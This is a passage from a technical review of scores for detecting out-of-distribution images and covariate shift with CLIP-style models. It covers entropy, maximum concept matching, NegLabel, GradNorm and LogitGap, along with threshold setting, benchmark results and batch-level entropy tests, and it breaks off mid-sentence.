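That ranking may be poor, especially for entropy with a long class list. Suppose the similarities of 1,000 classes have a standard deviation of 0.020, except that one class is 0.10 above the average. The variance is about 0.0004 + 0.10²/1,000 = 0.00041, so that class contributes only about 2% of it. An image with no such class but a standard deviation of 0.022 has a variance of 0.00048 and therefore a lower entropy at τ = 1, where entropy mostly measures how much the similarities vary across the whole list. At τ = 0.01, the exponentials give classes far below the top one almost no weight, so entropy depends on the top class and the classes close to it.

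Rounding can also destroy the ranking. With 1,000 classes, both of these entropies are within 0.0003 of the maximum of 6.908. Near that value, 16-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.004 apart, so storing the entropies in that format would round them to the same value. Computing the variance of the similarities directly avoids the problem.

### Maximum concept matching

The best-known score for CLIP is maximum concept matching (MCM), which Ming and colleagues proposed in 2022. It is the top softmax probability at a temperature that the user chooses:

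$$S_{\text{MCM}} = \max_k \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

The default is τ = 1, a hundred times CLIP's own temperature. If the score is below a threshold λ, the image counts as belonging to an unlisted class. The expansion above shows what MCM measures at this temperature:

$$S_{\text{MCM}} \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{s_{\max} - \bar s}{\tau}\right)$$

MCM therefore ranks images by how far the top similarity exceeds the average, a gap that has little effect on entropy at τ = 1 when the label list is long. The expansion also explains why Ming and colleagues got similar results for every τ from 0.5 to 100. Raising τ over that range shrinks the scores towards 1/K but hardly changes their order.

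Subtracting the average helps because some images are more similar than others to every prompt. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured this for CLIP ViT-B/16 with ImageNet's class names. Converted from logits to similarities, the top class averaged 0.308 for ImageNet photographs and 0.287 for texture images, a difference of 0.021. But the textures were more similar to the remaining classes (0.189 compared with 0.173), so the top class's lead over the rest was 0.135 for ImageNet and 0.098 for textures, a difference of 0.037. In Ming and colleagues' tests, the AUROC for separating ImageNet from textures was 71.68% with the raw top similarity and 86.11% with MCM.

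The softmax made little difference on short, specialised lists. With only car models on the list, both scores had an average AUROC above 99.8%, because a landscape looks nothing like a car.

### What the MCM theorem guarantees

Ming and colleagues also proved a result about the softmax. They assume that an image of an unlisted class has nearly equal similarities to the classes below its top one. Precisely, its second-highest similarity $s_2$ exceeds the average of the K − 1 classes other than the top one by less than some number δ. Let $\lambda_{\text{raw}}$ be the threshold for a detector that uses the raw top similarity. The theorem states that if

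$$\tau > T = \frac{\lambda(K-1)(\lambda_{\text{raw}} + \delta - s_2)}{K\lambda - 1}$$

then MCM wrongly accepts no larger a share of unlisted-class images than the raw detector does. The proof has four steps:

1. MCM accepts an image when $\sum_i e^{(s_i - s_{\max})/\tau} < 1/\lambda$.
2. Because $e^x \ge 1 + x$, this implies $\sum_i (s_{\max} - s_i) > (K - 1/\lambda)\tau$.
3. By the assumption, the sum on the left is less than $(K-1)(s_{\max} - s_2 + \delta)$, so $s_{\max}$ must exceed $s_2 - \delta + (K - 1/\lambda)\tau/(K-1)$.
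4. If τ > T, that bound is above $\lambda_{\text{raw}}$, so the raw detector accepts the image too.

Some δ always satisfies the assumption, because two cosine similarities can't differ by more than 2. The result is useful only if δ is small enough to keep T below the chosen temperature.

To check this, Ming and colleagues used a list of 100 ImageNet classes and photographs of unlisted plants. From histograms they estimated $\lambda_{\text{raw}}$ ≈ 0.26, δ ≈ 0.03, $s_2$ ≈ 0.23 and λ ≈ 0.011, which gives T ≈ 0.65, below 1. This result is sensitive to λ, because the formula divides by Kλ − 1 and λ is barely above 1/K. If λ were 0.0105, T would be about 1.25 and the guarantee would not apply. The value of $s_2$ also varies between images, so a check with a typical value does not cover every image.

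A higher temperature also doesn't make the condition much easier to meet. The threshold λ depends on τ and approaches 1/K as τ rises, so T rises almost in proportion to τ. At high temperatures, the condition is essentially that the lead MCM requires, about 0.10 in this example, exceeds $\lambda_{\text{raw}} + \delta - s_2$, which is 0.06.

The theorem compares MCM with a score that uses no softmax, so it doesn't show that τ = 1 is better than CLIP's own temperature. *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?* (Ming and Li, 2023) compared the two temperatures after tuning CLIP's prompts with CoOp on Caltech-101. With a ViT-B/32 encoder and thresholds that accepted 95% of listed-class images, the top probability at CLIP's own temperature wrongly accepted 26.40% of unlisted-class images, while MCM accepted 6.17%.

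### What has surpassed MCM

MCM reached an average AUROC of 91.49% in 2022, using a ViT-L/14 encoder and ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the label list. The images from outside those classes were plants, textures and two collections of scenes. MCM needed no training, yet it slightly outperformed a method trained on ImageNet, which reached 90.11%.

Later methods do much better. *OpenOOD*, the benchmark that counts a blurry dog as in-distribution, has one group of unlisted classes close to ImageNet's and another that is more distant. *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports these AUROCs for methods that use CLIP without training it on ImageNet:

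| Method | Close classes | Distant classes |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 60.11% | 84.77% |
| NegLabel | 75.18% | 94.85% |
| AdaNeg | 76.70% | 96.43% |
| CoEvo, the paper's own method | 74.65% | 96.70% |

MCM's figures are lower here than in 2022 partly because the test images are different. NegLabel's advantage comes from a longer class list. It adds about 10,000 "negative" labels from WordNet, a lexical database, choosing those least similar to the listed names. Its score is the share of the softmax total that falls on the listed classes:

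$$S_{\text{NegLabel}} = \frac{\sum_{\text{listed}} e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_{\text{listed}} e^{s_k/\tau} + \sum_{\text{negative}} e^{s_m/\tau}}$$

A bicycle photograph can now match "bicycle", which lowers the probabilities of dog, cat and horse. A score computed from only the three original logits can't reflect that match.

Unlisted classes that closely resemble listed ones remain hard to detect. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, collected 655 images from ImageNet's own validation set that show something outside its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, labelled "electric ray". They tested eight conventional classifiers and eight CLIP-style models with many scores, including entropy, MCM and NegLabel. When the threshold accepted 95% of the correctly listed images, every combination of model and score also accepted at least 51% of the mislabelled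 ones.

### GradNorm

*On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) introduced GradNorm for conventional classifiers, whose last layer multiplies a feature vector x by a matrix of weights. GradNorm takes the derivative of KL(u‖p) with respect to each of those weights and uses the sum of the absolute values as the score, rather than KL(u‖p) itself.

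The formula for KL(u‖p) makes this easy to work out. With the temperature at 1, the derivative of logsumexp(z) with respect to $z_k$ is $p_k$, and the derivative of the mean is 1/K. The weight that connects feature i to class k therefore has the gradient $x_i(p_k - 1/K)$, and the sum splits into two factors:

$$S_{\text{GradNorm}} = \left(\sum_i |x_i|\right)\left(\sum_k \left|p_k - \tfrac{1}{K}\right|\right)$$

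GradNorm is the product of two factors, the size of the feature vector and the total absolute distance of the posterior from uniform. On an ImageNet classifier, with unlisted images from the same four collections as in the MCM tests, the average AUROC was 74.65% for the feature factor alone, 81.66% for the posterior factor alone and 86.31% for their product. GradNorm also clearly outperformed KL(u‖p), probably because an improbable class can add at most 1/K to the posterior factor. Once the probability of deer is close to zero, lowering it further barely changes that factor.

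The feature factor may be less useful for CLIP. The class embeddings act as the last layer's weights and the image embedding acts as x, but CLIP rescales every image embedding to length one. The sum of the absolute coordinates then depends only on how evenly the embedding is spread over its dimensions. If GradNorm used the L2 norm of the gradients, the feature factor would be 1 for every image, and the score would depend only on the posterior.

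### LogitGap

LogitGap, from the 2025 paper by Liang, Hou and colleagues, is the average lead of the top logit over all the others. If $z'_1, \dots, z'_K$ are the logits from highest to lowest, then

$$S_{\text{LogitGap}} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=2}^{K}(z'_1 - z'_j)$$

Liang and colleagues argue that the softmax discards the absolute size of the logits and that LogitGap preserves it. Their example has two sets of three logits, (0.56, −0.98, −0.98) and (0.98, −0.63, −0.50), both of which give a top probability of 0.70. But LogitGap, which like the softmax uses only differences between logits, also scores them almost equally, at 1.540 and 1.543. The highest logit does distinguish them, at 0.56 and 0.98.

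LogitGap is close to MCM. Apart from a constant factor, it is the top similarity minus the average similarity, which is also what MCM measures at high temperatures. Liang and colleagues present a theorem that LogitGap wrongly accepts no more images of unlisted classes than MCM does if the temperature τ exceeds 2(K − 1), which is 1,998 for ImageNet. At such temperatures, the two scores rank images almost identically. The last step of the proof also requires a stronger condition, τ ≥ 2(K − 1)λ/(λ − 1/K), where λ is MCM's threshold. No temperature meets this condition, because λ gets closer to 1/K as τ rises.

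The practical difference comes from a version of LogitGap that averages only over the N highest logits. Logits far down the list are similar for listed and unlisted classes, so they add mostly noise. Liang and colleagues either set N to 20% of a long class list or estimate it from 100 listed-class images. For the estimate, they mix pairs of image embeddings and add noise to imitate unlisted classes, then choose the N that best separates the average lower-ranked logits of the real and imitation images. For ImageNet this gave N = 88. They tested CLIP ViT-B/16 on three sets of unlisted classes, all harder than plants or textures:

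| Score | Average AUROC | Unlisted images wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, logsumexp(z) | 74.80% | 81.61% |
| Highest logit | 76.96% | 77.47% |
| MCM | 77.15% | 78.83% |
| LogitGap, N = 200 | 79.23% | 75.18% |
| LogitGap, N = 88 | 79.41% | 74.92% |

The right-hand column again uses thresholds that accept 95% of listed-class images. The improvement is consistent but small, and even the best score accepts three quarters of the images from unlisted classes.

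### When the scores disagree

Adding one more posterior to the camera example shows how the scores differ. All of the values are for the same temperature:

| Score | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.75, 0.249, 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Entropy (lower is more confident) | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| KL(u‖p) | 0.51 | 0.91 | 1.76 |
| GradNorm's posterior factor | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
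| LogitGap, all classes | 2.08 | 1.97 | 3.86 |

Entropy depends on how the probability outside the top class is divided, which the top probability ignores. Entropy therefore ranks the picture with a top probability of 0.75 as more confident than the one with 0.80, because only one other class has substantial probability in the 0.75 picture. GradNorm's posterior factor gives the same ranking as the top probability here. It always does when only one class is above 1/K, since the factor then equals $2(p_{\max} - 1/K)$.

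LogitGap and KL(u‖p) both reward the classifier for ruling out deer, but LogitGap does not put the fox-or-badger picture above the one with a clear fox. The two scores are related by

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\,S_{\text{LogitGap}} = \text{KL}(u\,\|\,p) + \log K + \log p_{\max}$$

LogitGap thus adds a penalty for a low top probability, which reverses the order in this case. When one class has nearly all the probability, $\log p_{\max}$ is close to zero, and the two scores rank images in almost the same order.

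The largest comparison of entropy with the top probability used conventional classifiers. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, tested 525 ImageNet models on unlisted classes at eleven levels of difficulty. They selected the classes separately for each model and score, because classes chosen to be hard for the top probability would have given the other scores an unfair advantage. Entropy was better in most cases. Using the highest logit without a softmax worsened detection for most models but greatly improved it for some, including the best one. For CLIP, the choice of score also depends on τ. With a long list of classes, entropy makes sense at CLIP's own temperature, but the top probability is safer at τ = 1.

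### Setting a threshold

The usual threshold accepts 95% of a reference set of ordinary images. These images don't need individual labels, but someone has to know that they are ordinary:

1. Choose the model, prompts, class list and temperature, and keep them fixed.
2. Compute the score for every reference image.
3. Sort the scores and place the threshold so that the least confident 5% fall outside it. With 1,000 images and MCM, it goes just above the 50th-lowest score. With entropy, it goes just below the 50th-highest.
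4. Flag any new image that falls on the wrong side.

This sets the false-alarm rate at about 5% without using any changed images, but measuring the share of changed images that the alarm detects requires testing it on some. The false-alarm rate is an estimate, with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points for 1,000 reference images and 2.2 points for 100. The reference set should have a realistic mix of classes. If it contains mostly deer, which are easy for the model, unchanged images of badgers may set off the alarm.

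A threshold chosen for one class list may not work for another. The MCM threshold of 0.011 worked for 100 classes, where a uniform posterior gives each class 0.01. With ten classes, every image would pass because the top probability is always at least 0.1. With 1,000 classes tied behind the top one, an image would need a similarity gap of 2.4 to pass, which is impossible because cosine similarities cannot differ by more than 2. Dividing entropy by log K does not solve the problem, because the same similarity gap can give a low normalised entropy on a short list and a high one on a long list.

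Changing τ changes every score, so it also requires a new threshold. No formula converts the old threshold into the new one, because the order of the images can change too. Ming and Li note that users need to tune τ for each dataset, and they then have to repeat the whole procedure.

New prompts change the class embeddings and therefore every similarity. Ming and colleagues tested MCM with ViT-L/14 and found that averaging five prompts per class instead of using one, then resetting the threshold, reduced the share of unlisted images that passed from 38.17% to 35.23%. The effect can be far larger. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (Ju, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) added clinical details to the prompts of medical models and tested whether MCM could detect everyday photographs as out-of-distribution. One version of the new prompts raised the AUROC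 from 76.4% to 82.4% for a model of eye images, while another lowered it from 62.9% to 13.3% for a general medical model.

An AUROC of 13.3% means that the foreign images usually had higher scores than the medical ones. Ju and colleagues found that some models assigned nearly all everyday photographs to a single medical category with high confidence. Resetting the threshold would restore the 5% false-alarm rate but leave nearly all of the foreign images undetected. After a change of prompts, it is therefore worth testing a few images that should be flagged.

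The reference images can also stop being representative. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that MCM gets much worse at detecting unlisted classes when the listed-class images come from ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R or ImageNet-V2. If a change of style lowers the scores of listed-class images, a threshold set on photographs will reject more than 5% of them. These extra rejections are errors when the goal is to detect unlisted classes, but they are useful for detecting covariate shift.

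## How well these scores separate shifted images from ordinary ones

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag a sketch of a dog. They therefore test detectors differently, and the same score can do well on one test and no better than chance on another.

### What should the alarm flag?

Some researchers want a detector to flag any image whose style or quality has changed. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Detecting Covariate Shifts with Vision-Language Foundation Models*, argue for this because classifiers still lose a lot of accuracy on such images, despite much work on making them robust. *Covariate Shift Detection via Domain Interpolation Sensitivity* gives transparency as another reason, since people who rely on a decision may want to know that the image came from an unfamiliar domain. For self-driving cars, *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models* (2025) argues that the same detector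 should flag both unfamiliar objects and lighting.

Other researchers want the detector to flag only images of unlisted classes, so it should accept a shifted image if its class is on the list. Their "full-spectrum" tests mix shifted images of listed classes with ordinary ones. *OpenOOD v1.5* includes such tests, and *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) and *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) also use them.

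Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, want a detector to flag whatever the classifier gets wrong. They point out that a classifier is always wrong about an image from a class not on its list but may well be right about a sketch of a listed class, so rejecting every sketch would discard many correct predictions. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) objects that this makes the detection of shift depend on the particular model, so two models may reject quite different images from the same dataset. This is a problem for someone checking whether a camera lens has fogged up, though not for someone deciding whether to trust a particular prediction.

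Suppose that a wildlife camera with the classes fox, deer and badger takes six pictures, and that the night pictures are the shifted ones:

| Picture | Prediction | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Fox by day | right | 0.1 |
| Half-hidden badger by day | wrong | 0.9 |
| Fox at night | right | 0.2 |
| Deer at night | right | 0.3 |
| Badger at night | wrong | 0.8 |
| Stray dog by day | wrong (unlisted) | 0.7 |

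Entropy detects errors with an AUROC of 100%, because all three wrong predictions have higher entropy than all three right ones. Its AUROC for detecting unlisted classes is 60%, because the dog has higher entropy than only three of the five listed animals. Among listed animals, entropy separates night pictures from daytime ones no better than chance, ranking three of the six pairs correctly.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, found a similar pattern in real classifiers. They collected 31,807 photographs in 637 classes that are missing from ImageNet's list. The photographs come from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet, so they should differ from ImageNet in class but hardly in style. Yang and colleagues mixed them with images of listed classes and tested 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. These are the average AUROCs for the top probability:

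| Images of listed classes | Flagging unlisted classes | Flagging wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 79.8% | 86.9% |
| ImageNet-C | 55.5% | 80.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 48.0% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.4% | 76.8% |

On sketches, the top probability was slightly worse than chance at identifying images of unlisted classes, because the networks were often less confident about a sketch of a listed class than about an ordinary photograph of an unlisted one. But many of the low-confidence predictions on sketches were wrong, so the same scores detected errors fairly well.

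### Direct tests with CLIP

Heng and Soh tested CLIP on the first of these aims. Their benchmark, ImageNet-CS, has six shifted datasets derived from ImageNet, and a detector should flag the images in all of them. Using zero-shot detection methods, they found that CLIP-style models detected the shifted images better than conventional supervised detectors. However, a detector can outperform others and still miss most of the shifted images.

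The LogitGap paper by Liang and colleagues includes a test that shows how many images get through. They tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on one or four labelled photographs from each ImageNet class and then tried to separate ordinary ImageNet photographs from three shifted sets. They used two tuning methods, CoOp and ID-Like. ID-Like also learns prompts for images that resemble the listed classes without belonging to them. The table gives the AUROC on each set with the method's usual score and with LogitGap. The last column is the average share of shifted images that pass when the threshold accepts 95% of ordinary photographs:

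| Tuning method and score | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch | Shifted images that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp, one photograph per class | 72.44% | 77.40% | 67.21% | 81.15% |
| The same, with LogitGap | 71.14% | 79.77% | 68.37% | 79.50% |
| ID-Like, one photograph per class | 75.51% | 88.65% | 75.31% | 67.83% |
| The same, with LogitGap | 77.28% | 89.99% | 76.06% | 65.63% |
| CoOp, four photographs per class | 73.53% | 79.20% | 68.54% | 79.31% |
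| The same, with LogitGap | 71.94% | 80.62% | 69.23% | 78.82% |
| ID-Like, four photographs per class | 71.93% | 84.80% | 67.45% | 78.01% |
| The same, with LogitGap | 71.16% | 86.31% | 66.80% | 76.84% |

Every score did better than chance, but even the best combination missed about two thirds of the shifted images. LogitGap lowered the AUROC in four of the twelve comparisons, three of them on ImageNet-R, although Liang and colleagues describe its gains as consistent.

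ImageNet-A was the easiest set to detect in every row. Its photographs were chosen because another network misclassified them, so CLIP's predictions on them are probably uncertain. ImageNet-A images look like ordinary photographs, unlike those in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The scores therefore seem to depend more on how hard an image is for the model than on how unusual it looks.

ID-Like's average AUROC fell from 79.82% to 74.73% when it was tuned on more labelled photographs. Liang and colleagues suspect that the extra tuning makes CLIP overconfident, which would fit the calibration results for models tuned on few labels. Their comparison does not include entropy or untuned CLIP, so it is only indirect evidence about the entropy of zero-shot CLIP's predictions.

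Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested whether CLIP could do the opposite and accept shifted images of listed classes. They split ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 500 listed and 500 unlisted ones, with closely related classes on opposite sides. For example, the dalmatian is listed but the Great Pyrenees is not. They applied the same split to ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C to create a benchmark called ImageNet-FS-X. Its listed and unlisted images have the same mix of styles, so flagging a style doesn't help a detector tell them apart.

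All nine CLIP-based methods did worse once the benchmark included shifted images. MCM's AUROC fell from 74.32% to 68.83%, and that of NegPrompt, the best method, fell from 80.95% to 75.14%. The drops tended to be larger for methods tuned on a few labelled photographs, which suggests that tuning makes a detector depend on the style of its training images.

Corruption reduced AUROC the most. The AUROC for telling listed from unlisted classes was over 20% lower on ImageNet-C images than on ordinary ImageNet images. For MCM, such a drop would put AUROC below 60%. Blur and noise flatten the posterior whether or not the class is on the list, so scores for listed and unlisted classes differ less.

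Corrupted images can still get lower scores. Noda and colleagues show a photograph of a piano that MCM correctly accepts. Adding noise lowers the photograph's score considerably, making MCM less likely to accept it. The lower score counts as a failure in their benchmark but would count as a success in Heng and Soh's.

Noda and colleagues also used pictures from real wildlife cameras. The zero-shot methods distinguished listed from unlisted animals better at new camera locations than at familiar ones, but the locations were new only relative to the dataset's training pictures, which these methods hadn't used. Tuning with CoOp raised classification accuracy at the familiar locations from 7.63% to 40.79%, but the overall AUROC for detecting unlisted animals with the same score fell from 76.42% to 71.35%. A more accurate classifier therefore isn't necessarily better at detecting unlisted animals.

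### Changes of class and changes of style

Many detectors designed to find unlisted classes react strongly to style. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, newer detectors did even worse than the top probability when the images of listed classes were sketches. The highest logit had an AUROC of 41.0%, and a method based on distances to the nearest training images had 26.3%. When the images of listed classes were ordinary ImageNet photographs, no detector beat the top probability by a full percentage point.

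Three of the newer detectors flagged the renditions in ImageNet-R more readily than images of unlisted classes, even when both were similarly far from ImageNet photographs. Yang and colleagues made this comparison because the renditions might simply be further from those photographs than the unlisted classes are. They divided ImageNet-R and their own dataset into 100 groups each by distance to the nearest ImageNet photograph, measured with a network trained on a different collection.

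They also ran the detectors on networks with random weights. Such a network hasn't learned any classes, so a good detector should perform at chance on every set. The detectors did perform at chance on the new classes, but they tended to flag blurry images and accept noisy ones. Blur and noise can evidently change these scores without affecting how well a network recognises objects, because an untrained network recognises none.

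Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Their benchmark, IS-OOD, grades ImageNet-21K images on two eight-level scales, one for change in meaning and one for change in style. To separate the two, they trained a rotation of CLIP's embeddings on captions that varied either the object or the style, so that half of the rotated coordinates mostly describe the object and the other half mostly describe the style. An image's level on each scale depends on its distance from ImageNet photographs in the corresponding half of the coordinates.

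Long and colleagues tested eight detectors on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. When they used the top probability as the score, the AUROC for separating the graded images from ordinary ones rose by 5.6 percentage points for each level of change in meaning and fell by 2.0 points for each level of change in style. They concluded that changes in meaning matter more and that changes in style mainly interfere with detection.

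But the two scales have no common unit, so a one-level change in meaning may not be as large as a one-level change in style. ImageNet-21K also contains few drastic changes of style, so Long and colleagues generated images in 51 styles, including pixel art and papercut. On these images, stronger styles made detection easier for five of the eight detectors, though detection by top probability improved by only 0.2 points per level. A moderate change of style may obscure an unfamiliar object, while an extreme change can itself look unfamiliar.

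This partly reconciles the two studies, since Yang and colleagues used sketches and other renditions, which differ sharply from photographs. Neither study tested CLIP as the classifier, but the results from ImageNet-FS-X suggest that CLIP's scores also do not reliably distinguish the two kinds of change.

### Missed errors and false alarms

If the goal is to detect wrong predictions, entropy misses those that are as confident as right ones. A shift can cause such errors by lifting one wrong class above the rest. Lin, Haghighat and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models*, measured how many errors get through with CLIP ViT-B/16. They set the threshold to accept 95% of right predictions, and these are the shares of wrong predictions that it also accepted:

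| Score | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 78.08% | 72.86% | 77.66% |
| Top probability | 71.00% | 68.32% | 77.74% |

About three quarters of the errors therefore passed the entropy test. Some of these errors were not highly confident, because the threshold has to be loose enough to keep correct predictions that CLIP was unsure about. The paper's softmax formula has no temperature. If Lin and colleagues computed entropy that way, it mostly measured variation across the whole class list, which may also have put entropy at a disadvantage.

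The opposite mistake is to flag an ordinary photograph because it is ambiguous. Yang and colleagues left violas out of their dataset because people can hardly tell them from violins, which are on ImageNet's list. If a list included both instruments, an ordinary photograph of a violin could get a flat posterior even though the image has not shifted. A photograph that shows several listed objects can also get a flat posterior. Long and colleagues suggest that GradNorm performed worse on their generated images because these usually show a single object and so tend to have less uniform posteriors.

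The usual threshold gives false alarms on 5% of ordinary images, the ones with the most ambiguous predictions. Catching more shifted images means accepting more false alarms. Suppose the scores of ordinary and shifted images follow bell curves of the same width, with an AUROC of 72%, about the average for CoOp with one photograph per class. A threshold that catches 80% of the shifted images would then also flag half of the ordinary ones. Under the same assumption, a threshold with 5% false alarms would catch 21% of the shifted images. Liang and colleagues measured 19%, so the estimate of half is probably close.

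Ambiguous photographs are a smaller problem if the goal is to detect wrong predictions. In tests by Yang and colleagues on ordinary ImageNet photographs, the top probability had an AUROC of 79.8% for detecting unlisted classes and 86.9% for detecting errors. The tests differ only in that the second also counts misclassified photographs of listed classes as images to flag, and the networks were evidently unsure about many of these. Flagging them helps someone who wants to review doubtful predictions, but it misleads someone who takes every alarm as a sign of shift.

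### Signals from outside the posterior

Many researchers have responded to these failures by adding information that the posterior lacks. Lin and colleagues use labelled photographs to check whether an image resembles others of its predicted class:

1. They compute CLIP's embeddings of the labelled photographs and reduce them to 128 dimensions.
2. They fit a Gaussian distribution to the embeddings of each class.
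3. For a new image, CLIP predicts a class as usual. The method computes the log-density of the image's embedding under every class's Gaussian and puts these values through a softmax.
4. It averages the result for the predicted class with CLIP's top probability. A low average marks the prediction as a likely error.

One version of the method fits all the correlations between dimensions, while a simpler one fits only their variances. Lin and colleagues compared both with TrustVLM, which represents each class by a single average embedding. The Gaussians came from ordinary ImageNet photographs, and these are the AUROCs for detecting errors on shifted ones:

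| Score | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 78.78% | 78.84% | 74.82% |
| Top probability | 81.30% | 81.48% | 76.14% |
| TrustVLM | 83.03% | 82.12% | 64.28% |
| Gaussians with correlations | 86.19% | 82.45% | 68.83% |
| Gaussians with variances only | 85.32% | 83.51% | 70.34% |

The method clearly helped on ImageNet-V2, whose images look most like the labelled photographs. It helped less on corrupted images and made results worse on ImageNet-A.

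The third step explains much of this. A softmax over log-densities gives the same probabilities as Bayes' rule when all classes are equally common. The Gaussians are therefore a second classifier, trained on labels, and the score is high when that classifier agrees with CLIP's confident prediction. On ordinary satellite images from EuroSAT, where zero-shot CLIP is weak, the method reached an AUROC of 96.37% with CLIP ViT-B/32, compared with 61.03% for entropy. On ImageNet-A, the second classifier probably makes many mistakes of its own.

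The method needs at least ten labelled photographs per class to do this well, or 10,000 in total for ImageNet. Entropy needs no labels, and someone with that many could also use them to improve the classifier.

Because softmax scores depend only on how the classes compare with each other, an image in a strange style can still score high if it is far from every class but slightly closer to one. A score based on the density of training features avoids this. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models* proposes modelling the distribution of those features and flagging any image in a low-density region. This should catch both new classes and new styles, which suits the paper's aim, but users can't tell from the score which of the two has occurred.

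BayesVLM, the method in *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models*, estimates the uncertainty in each cosine similarity. It approximates the range of plausible model weights with a Gaussian distribution and calculates how much the similarity would vary over that range. In principle, this could identify a prediction that looks confident only because of one particular setting of the weights.

Accounting for uncertainty about the weights with BayesVLM made little difference in tests by Lin and colleagues on five unshifted datasets. With CLIP ViT-B/32, BayesVLM's AUROC for detecting errors was 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points above entropy's on four datasets and 2.7 points below it on textures. The top probability had a higher AUROC than BayesVLM on all five. The ViT-B/32 results are safer to use than those for ViT-B/16, because the paper's entropy and top-probability results for ViT-B/16 exactly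 match those for SigLIP on three datasets, which is probably a copying error. These results are weak evidence about shifted images, where uncertainty about the weights might matter more.

An ensemble adds information by combining models that make different mistakes. COOkeD, from Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, averages the posteriors of three classifiers: zero-shot CLIP, a linear classifier trained on CLIP's image embeddings, and a conventional network trained on the same labelled images. It then computes the entropy or top probability of the average. Entropy did better than the top probability at detecting unlisted classes that differ greatly from the listed ones. Averaging the three classifiers' top probabilities, rather than their full posteriors, worked worst, because each classifier can be confident about a different class.

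The table gives the AUROCs for detecting unlisted classes with the top probability, using CLIP ViT-B/16 and a ResNet-18. NINCO is a set of classes close to ImageNet's, and iNaturalist contains more distant ones:

| Images of listed classes | NINCO, zero-shot CLIP | NINCO, COOkeD | iNaturalist, zero-shot CLIP | iNaturalist, COOkeD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.06% | 82.22% | 88.54% | 93.01% |
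| ImageNet with shifted images included | 66.17% | 68.12% | 81.90% | 83.79% |

Including shifted images cut the ensemble's advantage from 7.2 to 2.0 points for the close classes and from 4.5 to 1.9 for the distant ones. The conventional network may be the reason, since its accuracy fell from 69.23% to 48.77% when the test included shifted images, while zero-shot CLIP's fell from 67.01% to 59.22%. The classifiers then disagree more often about shifted images of listed classes, so those images look like images of unlisted classes. If this explanation is right, the ensemble might be better at detecting shift, but Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested only the detection of unlisted classes.

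The ensemble helped most on images that CLIP handles badly. With a ResNet-50 as the conventional network, it raised the AUROC for detecting closely related unlisted classes from MCM's 71.85% to 92.54% on satellite images and from 61.84% to 79.40% on textures. NegLabel, which adds thousands of labels to the list, did worse than MCM on both. Apparently, when CLIP has trouble matching images to any names, extra class names help little but labelled images of the right kind are useful.

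On the full-spectrum test for ImageNet, a conventional ResNet-50 with the SCALE score had an average AUROC of 76.76%, slightly above the 75.44% of the best COOkeD ensemble. But the ResNet-50 classified only 54.35% of the listed images correctly, compared with 74.33% for the ensemble. A user who needs both classification and detection of shifted images might well prefer the ensemble.

Some methods instead track the target images as they arrive. The logit correction by Huang and colleagues keeps a running average of the predicted probabilities, and the covariance method by Tamang and colleagues keeps a running summary of the embeddings. Both raise accuracy on shifted images, but neither paper tests whether tracking helps detect them.

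Tracking could even disable an alarm for shift. Suppose a wildlife camera resets its entropy threshold every hour to flag the 5% of recent pictures with the highest entropy. When the camera switches to grainy infrared, it will flag many pictures at first. An hour later it will be flagging 5% again, even if every picture is still grainy. This may suit a user looking for stray dogs among the night pictures, but a user who wants to know that the pictures have changed has to keep comparing them with a fixed set from before the switch.

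## Average entropy over many images as a sign of shift and falling accuracy

A single image's entropy is a weak sign of shift, but averaging over many images cancels out most of the variation between them. Suppose the entropies of ordinary photographs have a standard deviation of 1.2 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms) and a shift raises their mean by 0.1 nats. If both sets were normally distributed, a random shifted image would have higher entropy than a random ordinary one only about 52% of the time. With a few thousand images in each set, the same rise would be easy to detect by comparing the averages.

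### Comparing a batch with a reference set

The simplest test subtracts the mean entropy of n reference images from that of n new images and divides the difference by its standard error, σ√(2/n), where σ is the standard deviation of entropy across images. It raises an alarm if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens 5% of the time when there is no shift. The test checks both directions because some shifts lower entropy by making predictions more confident. The entropies should come from the zero-shot model, since test-time adaptation lowers them.

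To detect a true rise of δ with a probability of 80%, each set needs

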